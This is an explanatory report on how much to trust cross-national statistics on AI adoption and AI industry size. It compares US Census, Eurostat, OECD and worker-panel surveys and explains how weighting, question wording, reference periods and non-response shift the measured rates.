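# How reliable are cross-national statistics on AI adoption and AI industry size?

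## What the statistics count

Adoption statistics estimate what share of a country's people, workers or firms use artificial intelligence (AI), while industry statistics estimate how much a country's AI companies sell or produce. Statistical offices, central banks, consultancies, market-research firms and AI developers all publish such figures. Governments use them to monitor national AI strategies and to judge who is ahead, especially among the United States, China and Europe.

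Estimates of AI adoption in recent studies differ by more than a factor of ten, according to *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026). For US firms in 2025, the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) gives a Census Bureau estimate of 9.7% in early August, while *Firm Data on AI* gives a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta estimate of 78% three months later.

A country can have high AI adoption and almost no AI industry, as might happen if every firm subscribed to a foreign chatbot. *Measuring Artificial Intelligence in Official Statistics*, an issues note for a G20 workshop, points out that adoption questions mostly take a yes or no answer, which does not help to value the software or the work that went into it. National accounts probably already include spending on AI under computer software or research and development, but without a label that would let statisticians separate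 it. When AI is built into a car, its cost may be counted only as part of the car's value.

### One invented country, several adoption rates

In a hypothetical country with 1,000 firms, 900 have 10 workers each, and 10% of these firms use AI. The other 100 have 250 workers each, and half of those firms use AI. That makes 140 adopters, 90 small and 50 large, so the firm-weighted rate, which counts every firm equally, is 14%.

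An employment-weighted rate weights each firm by its number of workers. The country has 34,000 workers, and the adopting firms employ 900 + 12,500 = 13,400 of them, so the rate is 39%. This is the share of workers whose employer uses AI, which readers easily mistake for the share of workers who use AI themselves. If 40% of the workers in adopting firms use AI at work and nobody elsewhere does, the total is 5,360 people, or 16% of workers. A survey that left out small firms would give a different figure, as would dividing the 5,360 people by a total population of, say, 68,000.

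| What the statistician counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Firms, each counting once | 140 of 1,000 | 14% |
| Firms, weighted by employment | 13,400 of 34,000 | 39% |
| Only firms with 100 or more workers | 50 of 100 | 50% |
| Workers who use AI at work | 5,360 of 34,000 | 16% |
| Inhabitants who use AI at work | 5,360 of 68,000 | 8% |

In real countries, some workers also use AI in firms that have not adopted it. If a tenth of the workers in the other 860 firms used a chatbot on their own initiative, the worker rate would rise to 22%, and neither firm rate would change.

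Employment is more concentrated in large firms in the United States than in the invented country. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board note, reports that firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of US firms but 27% of employment, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms but 56% of employment. Weighting by employment therefore affects adoption rates a good deal. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports four rates from the same survey answers, covering November 2025 to January 2026. AI was used in a business function at 18% of firms, or 32% weighted by employment, and by workers in their tasks at 23% of firms, or 41% weighted. The worker rates are higher partly because some workers used AI that their firm had not formally adopted.

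Secondary sources mix up such rates. Yotzov and colleagues cite a Census Bureau paper on early 2024 for an employment-weighted rate of 9%, while Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* cites the same paper for 20%. These are very unlikely to be the same quantity.

Employment weighting seems to explain only part of the gap between US estimates of AI adoption. Allen compares three estimates for late 2025: 18% of firms in the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), 41% of workers in a household survey, and an employment-weighted 78% from the Atlanta Fed. Allen thinks the differences come mostly from the mix of firms in each sample and the unit of analysis. The Census Bureau's own weighted figure suggests these matter less, since weighting raises its estimate from 18% to 32%, still 46 points below the Atlanta Fed's. Removing the weights from the Atlanta Fed's figure lowers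 it only to 69%, although that sample has far too many large firms to represent US firms in general. The surveys also asked different questions. The Atlanta Fed showed executives a list of seven technologies, including robotics and "other", and asked which ones their firm used, while the Census Bureau asked a single general question.

### The base and the period

Adoption rates for people can be percentages of everyone, adults, people of working age or internet users. The age range matters most. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, reports in *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) that a third of people in the EU had used generative AI, which produces text or images on request, in the three months before its 2025 survey. The share was 64% among those aged 16 to 24 and 7% among those aged 65 to 74. A rate that covers people up to age 64 will therefore be higher than one that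 covers people up to 74, even if nobody's behaviour changes. Writers can likewise divide Chinese user counts by the number of internet users or by the whole population.

Statistics on firms usually leave out those below a minimum size. The yearly EU enterprise survey excludes firms with fewer than 10 workers, which employ about a quarter of all employees, according to *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces. Differences in minimum size can reverse the ranking of two countries. *AI Measurement in ICT Usage Surveys* (Ek and Montagnier, 2021), a review for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists AI adoption at 14.1% in Japan for 2017 and 6.0% in Denmark for 2019. But the Japanese survey covered only firms with 100 or more employees, while the Danish one started at 10. Adoption was 12.1% among Danish firms with 100 to 249 employees and 23.5% among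 those with 250 or more, so with Japan's minimum size, Denmark's rate would probably have been level with Japan's or a little above it. South Korea's figure, 2.1% for 2018, counts establishments, meaning single sites. If a company uses AI in one of its ten offices, a count of firms records one adopter out of one, and a count of establishments records one out of ten.

The reference period, meaning the time a question covers, can halve an adoption rate. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that 61% of respondents in six countries, including the US, Japan and France, had ever used a standalone generative AI system, while 34% had done so in the past week. In Gallup's autumn 2025 survey of more than 22,000 US workers, nearly half used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, roughly a quarter at least a few times a week, and 12% daily, according to North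 State Journal's *How Americans use AI at work, according to new Gallup poll* (2026). A journalist could report any of the three Gallup figures as the adoption rate.

National surveys ask about AI use over different periods. *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence through household surveys* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, compares their questions. Britain's statistical office asked about the past month, Brazil and Slovenia ask about the last three months, Colombia asks about the last twelve, and Austria asks whether people have ever used such tools. The Korean question, at least in its English version, covers AI services people "know or have experience in", so the answers also count people who have only heard of a service.

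### What counts as AI

"AI" can mean any machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data, along with robots and speech recognition, or it can mean only generative AI or only large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The same executives' answers produced the Atlanta Fed's figures of 78% for AI of any kind and 54% for large language models.

The most authoritative definition of AI comes from the OECD, whose member countries agreed on it in 2019 and revised it in 2023. *What is AI?* explains the revised version, which defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce results that can affect the physical world or a virtual one. These results may be predictions, decisions, recommendations or content such as text. The system's objectives may be explicit or implicit, and systems vary in how autonomous they are and how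 much they adapt after deployment. The definition is broad enough to cover both systems that learned from data and systems whose rules people wrote by hand, so it includes the chess computer Deep Blue as well as ChatGPT.

Statisticians cannot simply put this definition in a survey and ask for a yes or a no. The OECD wrote it for its Recommendation on AI, a set of policy principles, and concedes that AI and other software lie on a continuum with no clear line between them. The definition also concerns the inner workings of a system, which its users seldom know. A shopkeeper can say what the accounting software does but probably not whether it infers anything. Printing a definition at the top of the page would not help much either, because Ek and Montagnier report that many respondents skip introductory texts. The ITU's experts, who wrote a similar definition for household surveys, want it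 given to questionnaire designers and interviewers but never shown to respondents.

Statistical offices turn to examples instead, but these cause problems of their own. When Statistics Sweden tested its AI definition on 15 firms and 5 public bodies, people who did not work directly with digital technology tended to read the examples and skip the definition, and so risked mistaking the examples for a list of requirements. Examples also differ between countries. The Swedish office tells respondents to leave out personal virtual assistants, while a 2018 Korean definition lists Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa as typical AI. Austria's question mentions the translation tool DeepL but Eurostat's list does not, so a person who uses AI only for translation may well answer yes to the first and no to the second. Examples can also become outdated. Austria's 2025 question still mentioned Google Bard,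 a name Google had dropped the year before.

Adoption figures also depend on whether they count AI that people use without noticing. For a survey that Gallup (2025) published with the investor Telescope, interviewers asked 4,000 US adults whether they had used AI-enabled products in the past week and, separately, whether they had used specific products such as Siri, Google Maps and Instagram. Nearly all had used at least one of the named products, but 64% did not realise that they were using AI, as Semafor's *Most people don't know AI is backing their everyday apps* reported. US adoption was therefore either almost complete or about a third, depending on which answer is counted. The ITU's experts recommend measuring only conscious use, since people cannot report what they do not notice. That is sensible, but it could make a country where AI arrives inside ordinary software look further behind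 than it is, compared with one where people open a chatbot.

### Errors, and three questions to ask of any figure

An estimate can be wrong even when every definition is settled. Sampling error is the part of the error due to chance, because a survey reaches some people or firms and not others, and it is the only part that statisticians can calculate easily. For a simple random sample, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured rate and n is the number of answers. That is about 2.5 percentage points either way for the Atlanta Fed's 1,032 answers and a rate of 78%, and about half a point for the roughly 20,000 firms that answer each round of the BTOS. Weighting widens both margins, but not nearly enough to explain a gap of 60 points.

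Non-response is a more serious problem, because a larger sample does not fix it. Suppose that in the invented country 20% of adopting firms fill in the questionnaire, but only 10% of the others do, because the subject interests them less. The survey then collects 28 answers from adopters and 86 from the rest, which gives an adoption rate of 25% when the true rate is 14%. Drawing the sample from an unrepresentative pool has the same effect. For *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026), the OECD surveyed more than 2,000 small and medium-sized firms through online platforms, and it says the sample is not representative. Of these firms, 61% used AI, compared with 17% of small and 30% of medium-sized firms in official statistics, according to Inc. Arabia's *61 percent of SMEs use AI but 76 percent remain early-stage adopters*.

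Measurement error is the gap between the answer and the truth. Some respondents do not know the answer. About a tenth of BTOS respondents in late 2025 said they didn't, but even if all of them worked for adopters, the adoption rate would rise from 18% to less than 30%. Others may answer untruthfully to look modern or obedient. In paid online surveys of a particular group, such as executives, some respondents only pretend to belong to the group. Yotzov and colleagues cite a study in which up to 80% did so, and give this as a reason for relying on unpaid respondents whose identity the Atlanta Fed had checked.

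These errors affect whether a figure is accurate by its own definition, but even an accurate figure may not be comparable across countries. Allen considers the BTOS the best source for the share of US businesses that have adopted AI, and nothing in the other surveys refutes that. But its question is narrower than the EU enterprise survey's, and the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) shows the result. Surveys of firms put Europe ahead of the United States, while surveys of workers show the reverse. Survey dates also matter. In the British counterpart of the Atlanta survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 61% in early 2025 to 71% around the turn of the year, so figures for two countries can differ by ten points just because one was collected in spring and the other in winter.

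Changes in survey wording also make adoption rates hard to compare over time. In November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, instead of only in producing goods or services, and the BTOS rate went from about 10% to 17% almost at once. That jump is a series break, not evidence of growth. The older, narrower question had understated adoption for two years, but because its wording stayed the same, it could still show the pace of change as long as the error held steady. Allen suspects it did not, because firms and employees were reluctant to admit using AI soon after chatbots appeared, when companies worried about security, and senior managers now feel some pressure to report it. If so, part of the measured rise reflects a greater willingness to report AI use.

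## Business surveys run by statistical offices

Statistical offices keep registers of almost every firm in their country, so they can draw random samples, which few other publishers of adoption rates can do. The two most important surveys for comparing the United States with Europe are the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) and the EU enterprise survey.

### How the American and European surveys work

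Each year the US Census Bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million businesses for the BTOS. The survey covers employers of every size but excludes farms, railways, religious organisations and government. The Bureau divides the sample into six panels of about 200,000 and surveys one panel every two weeks, so each business is surveyed once every twelve weeks (Census Bureau, *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, 2026). Most of the 24 questions cover topics such as sales, hiring and prices. One asks whether the business used AI in the last two weeks, with "yes", "no" and "do not know" as the possible answers, and another asks whether it expects to use AI in the next six months.

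This design makes the BTOS the fastest official source on AI adoption. Its weakness is that firms need not reply, and only about 10% do. Between November 2025 and February 2026, about 117,000 of the 1.2 million firms answered, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. The Bureau corrects for this by giving more weight to the kinds of firm that reply less often. If one in 20 of Ohio's smallest firms replied, each reply would stand for 20 firms. The weights depend on a firm's state, sector and size (up to 4 workers, 5 to 19, or 20 or more).

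The weights cannot correct for differences in how likely firms of the same kind are to respond. Two plumbing firms in Ohio with three workers each get the same weight, even if the one that uses AI was far more likely to answer. Firms can reply only through an online form, which probably favours those at ease with software, so the BTOS may overstate adoption somewhat, though the replies alone cannot show by how much. The adoption rate changed little, from 21.5% to 21.8%, when the Bureau replaced the whole sample at the end of July 2026, but any tendency of AI users to reply more often would affect both samples.

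National statistical offices in 32 countries run the EU enterprise survey each year, with Eurostat coordinating. It covers firms with 10 or more workers. The offices give each firm a list of eight technologies, including machine learning, speech recognition, image recognition and software that generates language, and ask whether it uses any of them for any business purpose. A firm that ticks at least one counts as an adopter. In many countries the law requires firms to answer, so the response rate is much higher than that of the BTOS.

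Listing specific technologies helps respondents remember which kinds of AI they use. The Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)* defines AI as systems that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence, but until October 2026 the survey question gave only a few examples, such as "natural language processing" and "virtual agents". A bookkeeper might answer no to that question but yes to one about software that turns speech into text. Longer lists also capture more adopters. According to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*, the most common AI activity in 2025 was analysing written language, at 11.8% of EU firms, followed by generating images, video or audio at 9.5% and generating language at 8.8%, while 20% of firms used AI for at least one of the eight activities listed. A survey that listed only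 the most common activity would have found little more than half of these adopters.

| | BTOS | EU enterprise survey |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Every two weeks | Yearly |
| Smallest firms covered | 1 employee | 10 workers |
| Question | One general question with examples | List of eight technologies |
| Period | Last two weeks | Current use |
| Replies | Voluntary, about 10% respond | Compulsory in many countries |
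| Latest rate | 25.0% (to 1 November 2026) | 20.0% (2025) |

### The change of question in November 2025

The original BTOS question asked about AI use "in producing goods or services". The Census Bureau chose this narrow wording to leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The replacement question asks whether a business uses AI "in any of its business functions".

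The Bureau made the change after interviewing respondents. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the Bureau's document on the findings. Some respondents did not see their business as a producer of goods or services and thought the question did not apply to them. Others first answered no but then said in conversation that they used AI for hiring, accounting, project management or research, or had it inside other software. Ramp sells software for managing company spending and publishes a rival adoption index, which stood at 46.6% of businesses in December 2025. It therefore had an interest in showing that the official figure was too low, but the quotations support its case.

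The new wording created a natural experiment, because the question changed while most other things stayed the same. The old series rose from 4.6% of firms at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation. The first result under the new question was 17.3%. A government shutdown had stopped the survey for about six weeks in between, so some of the increase could be real growth, but not much. The old series had risen by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September, according to Allen, and at that pace six weeks would add about half a point.

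The experiment's one flaw was that the Bureau added a long supplement of AI questions to the survey on the same day it changed the wording. If the supplement had encouraged people to report AI use, the rate should have dropped when it ended in February 2026. The rate fell from 18.9% to 17.5% but was back at 18.9% four weeks later. Swings of this size are expected because a different panel answers each time. The wording therefore accounts for nearly all of the jump.

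The effect of the new question differed greatly between sectors. Allen finds that the reported rate rose by 47% in professional services (such as law, consulting and engineering) and by 159% in manufacturing. Given the increases in points, this means the rate rose from about 23% to 33% in professional services and from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing. Professional firms were almost five times as likely as manufacturers to report using AI under the old question, but less than three times as likely under the new one. A country with many factories would therefore look worse under the old question than under the new one, and no single multiplier can convert old figures into new ones.

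Ramp reports that an unnamed Census economist who worked on the survey opposed the change, mainly because starting a new series meant giving up the ability to follow adoption from 2023 onward. Ramp's own claim that changing the question makes the earlier data essentially worthless is an exaggeration, since the old series still shows that adoption roughly doubled between early 2024 and September 2025. The Bureau did lose the link between the two periods. It could have kept that link by asking a random part of the sample the old question for some months, although the results from each wording would have been less precise.

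Firms' stated plans are still a useful guide to later AI use in the new series. Between November 2025 and January 2026, their answers implied that 22% would be using AI within six months, and the measured rate from mid-May to late July 2026 was between 20.6% and 21.8%. Goldschlag found that expectations under the old question also tracked later adoption well, and that they began to rise in August 2024, about six months before adoption sped up. Few other adoption surveys have had their forecasts checked in this way.

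### Predicting the American rate from European answers

The St. Louis Fed used the European survey to estimate what a broad question would have found in the United States before the Census Bureau asked one. About 21% of EU firms that use AI use it in production, compared with 35% for marketing and sales, 31% for organising business processes and 23% for accounting and controlling. A fifth of all EU firms use AI, so about 4% use it in production. The BTOS rate for the first quarter of 2025, under the old question, was about 7%, higher than the share of firms using AI in production in any European country except Austria and Sweden.

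Across European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production, and countries that rank high on one measure tend to rank high on the other. In the United States, 7% of firms used AI in production at the beginning of 2025. If the European relationship held there, 34% would have used it for some purpose, about the same as in the Netherlands. By October the old question gave 10%, from which the same relationship predicts 45%. But the new question gave only 17% in November.

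Firm size explains little of this gap. When the St. Louis Fed dropped firms with fewer than 10 workers from the BTOS to match the European threshold, the rate hardly changed, because the smallest American firms adopt AI about as often as those just above the cut-off. Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) uses newer figures, averaged over the six surveys up to early October 2026, and puts AI use at 23.3% of firms with one to four employees and 22.1% of those with 10 to 19.

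The BTOS's two-week reference period also seems to matter little, though the St. Louis Fed does not test it. A firm that uses AI once a quarter to prepare its accounts should answer no to the BTOS but could answer yes in Europe. According to Allen, 41% of US workers said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for their jobs, and 35% had done so in the previous week. If the same ratio held for firms, a broader period would raise the BTOS rate from 17% to about 20%.

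The St. Louis Fed suspects that asking a single general question lowers the BTOS rate, because two AI supplements that the Census Bureau added to the survey both found higher rates. The first, from December 2023 to February 2024, covered a wider set of technologies, and the second, in the winter of 2025–26, covered 15 business functions, such as finance and customer service. The second supplement's results suggest a modest effect, though. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports a rate of 18% for use in business functions, the same as the general question gave over the same weeks. Only the rate for workers' own tasks was higher, at 23%. The European list includes software that generates text, so 23% is probably the better match for the European question, but it is still 11 points below 34%.

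The prediction is more likely to be wrong, because it treats the old BTOS question as a measure of AI use in production as European firms understand that category. In the second supplement, AI-using firms most often used it in sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%), and production was among the least common functions. So fewer than 41% of the 18% of firms that used AI, or under 7.4% of all firms, used it in production. Yet 10% had said yes to the old question two months earlier. Some of those firms must have been reporting other uses, perhaps because a law office regards all its work as producing a service. Applying the European relationship to that 10% will therefore predict too high a rate. The change of wording raised the American rate by a factor of about 1.7, far less than five.

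The ratio also varies within Europe. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), the paper on which the St. Louis Fed's article draws, puts AI use in production at 9% of firms in Sweden, where 35% used AI for some purpose. Applying that ratio of just under four to the American 7% would give 27%.

The best estimate of AI adoption among American firms in late 2025, measured roughly as in Europe, is therefore somewhat above 20%. The upper limit is 34%, but no American survey of comparable design has come near it. The EU rate for 2025 was 20%, so the apparent European lead disappears. American firms were about level with the EU average or slightly ahead, and well behind Denmark's 42%. The same economists' surveys of workers show a clearer American lead.

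Within the United States, surveys of executives find much higher adoption rates than the BTOS does, and the reason is disputed. John Haltiwanger, a co-author of the paper on the second supplement, argues in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026) that the BTOS can reproduce those rates. Among larger firms in the sectors that use AI most, it gives a rate of 50% to 70%, which Haltiwanger considers consistent with the Atlanta Fed's figure of nearly 80% and with 58% in a survey of finance chiefs. But the Atlanta Fed's figure covers the whole economy, and the BTOS approaches it only among those firms, so some of the difference must come from the question or from who answers it.

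### The latest figures, and a second change of wording

The BTOS rate rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Until May, the growth came from firms with 20 or more employees, while the Census Bureau saw no significant change among smaller ones. Small firms then began to catch up. In the Bureau's May data, fewer than 20% of firms with up to four employees used AI, compared with 23.3% in Willison's average to October. Willison's average for firms with 250 or more employees was 40.7%.

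A year earlier, AI use among large firms had seemed to be falling. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of BTOS data under the title "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". The rate for firms with 250 or more employees had fallen from about 14% to 12% over the summer. By Allen's breakdown of the replies, only about 440 firms of that size answer in each round, so one round's result is uncertain by about 3 points either way. Averaging six rounds reduces that to a little over 1 point. The Bureau had also replaced its whole sample in July 2025, just as the decline began. A 2-point decline was therefore weak evidence that large companies were abandoning AI. Under the new question, their rate rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October.

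On 19 October 2026 the Bureau changed the question again because an executive order had told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The survey now asks businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The Bureau also replaced technical terms in the examples with more familiar uses, such as marketing, coding, forecasting and customer service. In Kent Applied's table, the first two results under this wording are 24.2% and 25.0%. The earlier trend of about 0.3 points per round would have given 24.9% and 25.2%, and the differences are within the sampling error.

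The rewording may still have had an effect. The odd new name could have put some respondents off while the clearer examples helped others recognise their own use, and the two effects might have cancelled out. Kent Applied starts a new line in its chart at this point, which is the cautious choice. Firms in the BTOS see the question again every twelve weeks, so any confusion over the name should fade, and the reported rate could then rise even if adoption had not changed.

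Europe's newest figures are still from the 2025 survey, which Eurostat published in December 2025. They put AI adoption in the EU at 20.0%, up from 13.5% in 2024, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025), and from 7.7% in 2021, according to the EU's data portal, data.europa.eu. Denmark led with 42.0%, followed by Finland with 37.8% and Sweden with 35.0%, while Romania had 5.2%, Poland 8.4% and Bulgaria 8.5%. This range is far wider than any plausible difference between the EU average and the United States.

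The European series may also contain a small break, because the 2025 questionnaire was probably the first to list generating images, video or audio as a use of AI. In 2025, 9.5% of firms used AI this way, yet Eurostat does not include it among the uses that grew most since 2024, which were analysing written language (up 4.9 points) and generating language (up 3.4 points). If the 2024 questionnaire had listed it, more than 6% of firms must already have been doing it then, which is more than were generating language. If the option was new in 2025, some of the rise in AI adoption from 13.5% to 20% came from adding it to the questionnaire.

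The newest American figure, 25%, is from November 2026, while the newest European one, 20%, is from 2025. The EU rate rose by 6.5 points in the last year measured. Another rise of that size would bring it to 26.5% in the 2026 survey, slightly above the BTOS rate, though more firms count as adopters under the EU question.

### Other national surveys and the OECD's common table

Statistics Canada asks whether a business used AI in producing goods or delivering services over the last twelve months. The wording is almost identical to the question the US Census Bureau dropped, which covered only two weeks. In the second quarter of 2025 the Canadian rate was 12.2%, double that of a year earlier. The gap with the EU's 20% may be due to narrower question wording rather than lower adoption. If broader wording raised the Canadian rate by a factor of 1.7, as it did in the US, the rate would be about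 21%, though this would include some firms that had tried AI months earlier and stopped.

Like the BTOS, the survey run by Britain's Office for National Statistics is fortnightly and voluntary, and it includes very small firms. But it gives firms a list of AI technologies and asks which ones they currently use. In late September 2025, 23% of firms used at least one, while the BTOS figure was still 10%. Two months later, the broader American question gave 17%. The British list, like the European one, probably identifies users whom a general question misses, so the gap is poor evidence that British firms use AI more than American ones.

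Even a single statistical office can produce very different rates for the same country. In a separate survey on AI that Statistics Denmark ran in 2024, roughly half of the firms that answered said they used generative AI. In the EU enterprise survey, Denmark's rate for AI of any kind was 27.5% that year, before rising 14.5 points to 42.0% in 2025. Generative AI is only one type of AI, so its rate should have been lower than the rate for all AI. A questionnaire devoted to AI, which asks about each type of technology and what the firm does with it, may remind people of more uses.

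The OECD compiles national results in one table and, where it can, reports them for firms with 10 or more workers. It also publishes a model questionnaire that countries can adopt. The common size threshold makes national results easier to compare, and the OECD can apply it to any survey that includes firms with as few as 10 workers. For the United States, Britain and Canada, this only requires leaving out the smallest firms. The OECD cannot apply it to surveys with a higher minimum size, such as Japan's in 2017. South Korea's count of establishments would also be hard to convert to a count of firms, because the statistical office would have to know which sites belong to the same company.

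Recalculation cannot change the question firms answered or the period it covered. Those are the larger problems, at least in the American survey, where the size threshold hardly mattered. The OECD's table is therefore most reliable for comparing European countries with each other, because their statistical offices use the same questionnaire. For countries outside Europe, a gap of five or even ten percentage points may reflect only differences in wording.

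## Surveys of workers and the public

Business surveys miss AI use at home and any use at work that employers don't know about. Surveys of individuals cover both, but few researchers outside statistical offices have a list of a country's inhabitants from which to draw a random sample. Many instead use online panels, whose members are paid to answer questionnaires.

### The seven-country worker survey

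The best-designed comparison of American and European workers relies on such a panel. Bick and colleagues surveyed workers in the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands. They had about 5,000 respondents per country in May and June 2025 and about 3,000 per country in January and February 2026. Respondents in every country read the same short definition of generative AI and then answered "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The wording follows a question about computers that the US government asked every few years from 1984 to 2003. The generative AI question sets no reference period, so somebody who opens ChatGPT once a quarter can truthfully answer yes.

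Bilendi, a commercial survey company, recruits the panel online and charged between $1.74 and $3.89 per completed questionnaire. To compensate for the lack of random sampling, the researchers set quotas so that Bilendi invited people of each sex, age band, education level, income band and region in proportion to their share of workers. They then weighted the answers to remove the remaining differences by raking, which adjusts for one characteristic at a time. If women are 48% of a country's workers but 52% of respondents, each woman's answer counts as 48/52, or 0.92, and each man's as 52/48, or 1.08. Adjusting for education next will slightly upset the balance between the sexes, so the algorithm repeats the adjustments until every characteristic matches the working population.

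In early 2026, 43% of US workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with an average of 32% in the six European countries, where rates ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in Britain. Sampling error is about 2 points either way in each country, which is too small to explain the American lead, even over Britain. Depending on the country, American workers were 18% to 68% more likely than European workers to use AI for their jobs, but only 11% to 41% more likely to use it outside work.

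The gap is widest in time spent using AI. Bick and colleagues also asked users how many days they had used AI in the past week and for how long, and estimate that US workers spent 5.2% of all working hours using it. This was about twice the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than three times that in Germany, France and Italy. Dividing these shares by the adoption rates gives roughly 12% of working time for American users and less than 7% for Italian users. The estimates are rough because respondents picked from time bands, such as one to four hours a day, and the researchers gave each band a single value. They used the same method for every country, so the ratios between countries should be more reliable than the hours themselves.

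Between the two waves, adoption rose by 3.6 points in the United States but by only 0.1 to 1.1 points in Germany, France and Italy. Bick and colleagues conclude that the countries are diverging, but this is less certain than the gap in adoption itself. Comparing the American change with that of a single European country involves four samples, and the margin of error is about 3 points, as large as the difference between the two changes.

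Bick and colleagues also had to correct the 2025 answers for a flaw in the questionnaire, which asked people whether they had heard of generative AI before asking whether they used it. In a later experiment, they gave this version to a random group and asked everyone else about use straight away. The second group reported more use, possibly because some people in the first group guessed that claiming never to have heard of AI would shorten the survey. The researchers therefore gave users in the 2025 wave more weight. If this adjustment is too large or too small, the growth rates are wrong as well.

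### Why American workers are ahead

Part of the lead comes from the jobs Americans do. In all seven countries, more than 50% of workers in computing and mathematical occupations use AI, compared with less than 27% in personal services. The rate is on average 25 percentage points higher among university graduates than among other workers. A country with more software developers and fewer hairdressers will have a higher rate even if its developers and hairdressers are no more likely to use AI than those abroad.

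To measure this effect, Bick and colleagues use an Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, a standard method in labour economics. They estimate how much each characteristic of a worker or firm raises an American worker's probability of using AI, and multiply that by the difference in how common the characteristic is:

explained gap = (X<sub>country</sub> − X<sub>US</sub>) × β<sub>US</sub>

Here X is the share of workers with the characteristic and β<sub>US</sub> is its effect in the United States. Suppose that 40% of Americans and 30% of Italians worked in offices, and that office work raised an American's probability of using AI by 30 points. Italy's smaller share of office workers would then explain 0.10 × 30 = 3 points of its gap. Together, differences in all the characteristics explain 6.1 points of the average gap of 10.9, or about 55%. Occupation, industry and firm size account for two-thirds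 of this, and age, education and sex for the rest.

Differences in the mix of jobs, firms and education explain the whole gap in AI use between Sweden and the United States, but none of the gap between Britain and the United States. The British rate would be even lower if Britain had the American mix.

Employers' attitudes may account for most of the rest of the gap between the United States and Europe. When the researchers added a question on whether the employer encourages staff to use AI, the model explained nearly the whole gap. But a firm whose staff already use AI may be more inclined to encourage it, so the influence could run either way. The American lead in actual use is still 11 points, whatever the explanation. The explanation matters more for forecasts, since a country can probably change what its managers encourage faster than it can change its industries.

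### What the checks on the panel can show

A survey panel can match the workforce in age, education and income and still attract people who are unusually fond of computers. To test for this, Bick and colleagues compared their data with other surveys on characteristics they had not used for quotas or weights. The American survey on which they modelled this one comes close to government figures for employment, hours, earnings, industry, time in the current job and work from home. Its rate of ChatGPT use also matches the rate in other surveys, including one that sampled addresses at random and reached people without internet access. This is good evidence that the American rate is about right, though the ChatGPT comparison dates from 2024.

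The evidence for Europe is thinner. The panel's mix of industries resembles official figures, with an average correlation of 0.79 over the seven countries, but that is little evidence of whether panel members use AI more than similar workers outside the panel. The only direct check on AI use is a comparison with Eurostat's household survey, which gives a correlation of 0.88 across countries. The two sources therefore rank countries similarly, but the correlation would be just as high if the panel overstated every country's rate by ten percentage points.

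Among workers aged 25 to 64, the two surveys differ by about 3 points in France, Sweden and the Netherlands, but by 9.9 in Germany and 12.5 in Italy. Eurostat's figure for Italy is the lower one and may be too low. An Italian consumer survey in April 2024 found that 20.1% of people had used AI in the previous month. A year later, Eurostat found 19.9% over three months, although use had presumably grown in between. If the seven-country survey's figure for Italy is too high instead, the American lead over Italy is larger than the 17 points in that survey.

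Bick and colleagues regard their rates as a lower bound because respondents do not notice some of their AI use, such as reading the AI-written summary above Google's search results. If the people who join the panel are keener on technology than other workers, the rates would also tend to overstate use in the workforce as a whole, and the two errors may partly cancel out.

### Eurostat's household survey

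In 2025 the EU's yearly household survey on internet use included questions on generative AI for the first time. National statistical offices surveyed around 330,000 people aged 16 to 74 face to face, by telephone or online, according to Our World in Data's *Share of people in European countries using generative AI tools* (2026). Unlike an online panel, the survey can reach people who never use the internet. The offices asked whether respondents had used tools such as ChatGPT or Midjourney in the last three months to create content such as text, images or code. Someone who uses ChatGPT only to look things up could reasonably say no, which may be one reason the rates are fairly low.

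The EU average was 33%. Among member states, Eurostat reports the highest rates in Denmark (48%), Estonia and Malta (both 47%) and Finland (46%), and the lowest in Romania (18%), Italy (20%) and Bulgaria (23%). Outside the EU, Norway reached 56%, while Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus among EU leaders in GenAI use* (2025) gives 18.6% for Serbia and 17.2% for Turkey.

Two publications give different figures for use at work from this survey's data. Eurostat's article on the results states that over 50% of people aged 25 to 64 use generative AI for work, while data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* puts the share at about one fifth. The 50% must be a share of generative AI users, who make up a third of the age group, because a little over half of a third is about a fifth. Comparing Eurostat's 50% with the American 43% would therefore wrongly suggest that Europe was ahead.

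Among people aged 16 to 74, 15.1% used generative AI for work. If about six in ten of them have a job, that is roughly 25% of workers. Bick and colleagues found 32%, but their figure covers six countries, none in eastern Europe, where adoption is mostly low.

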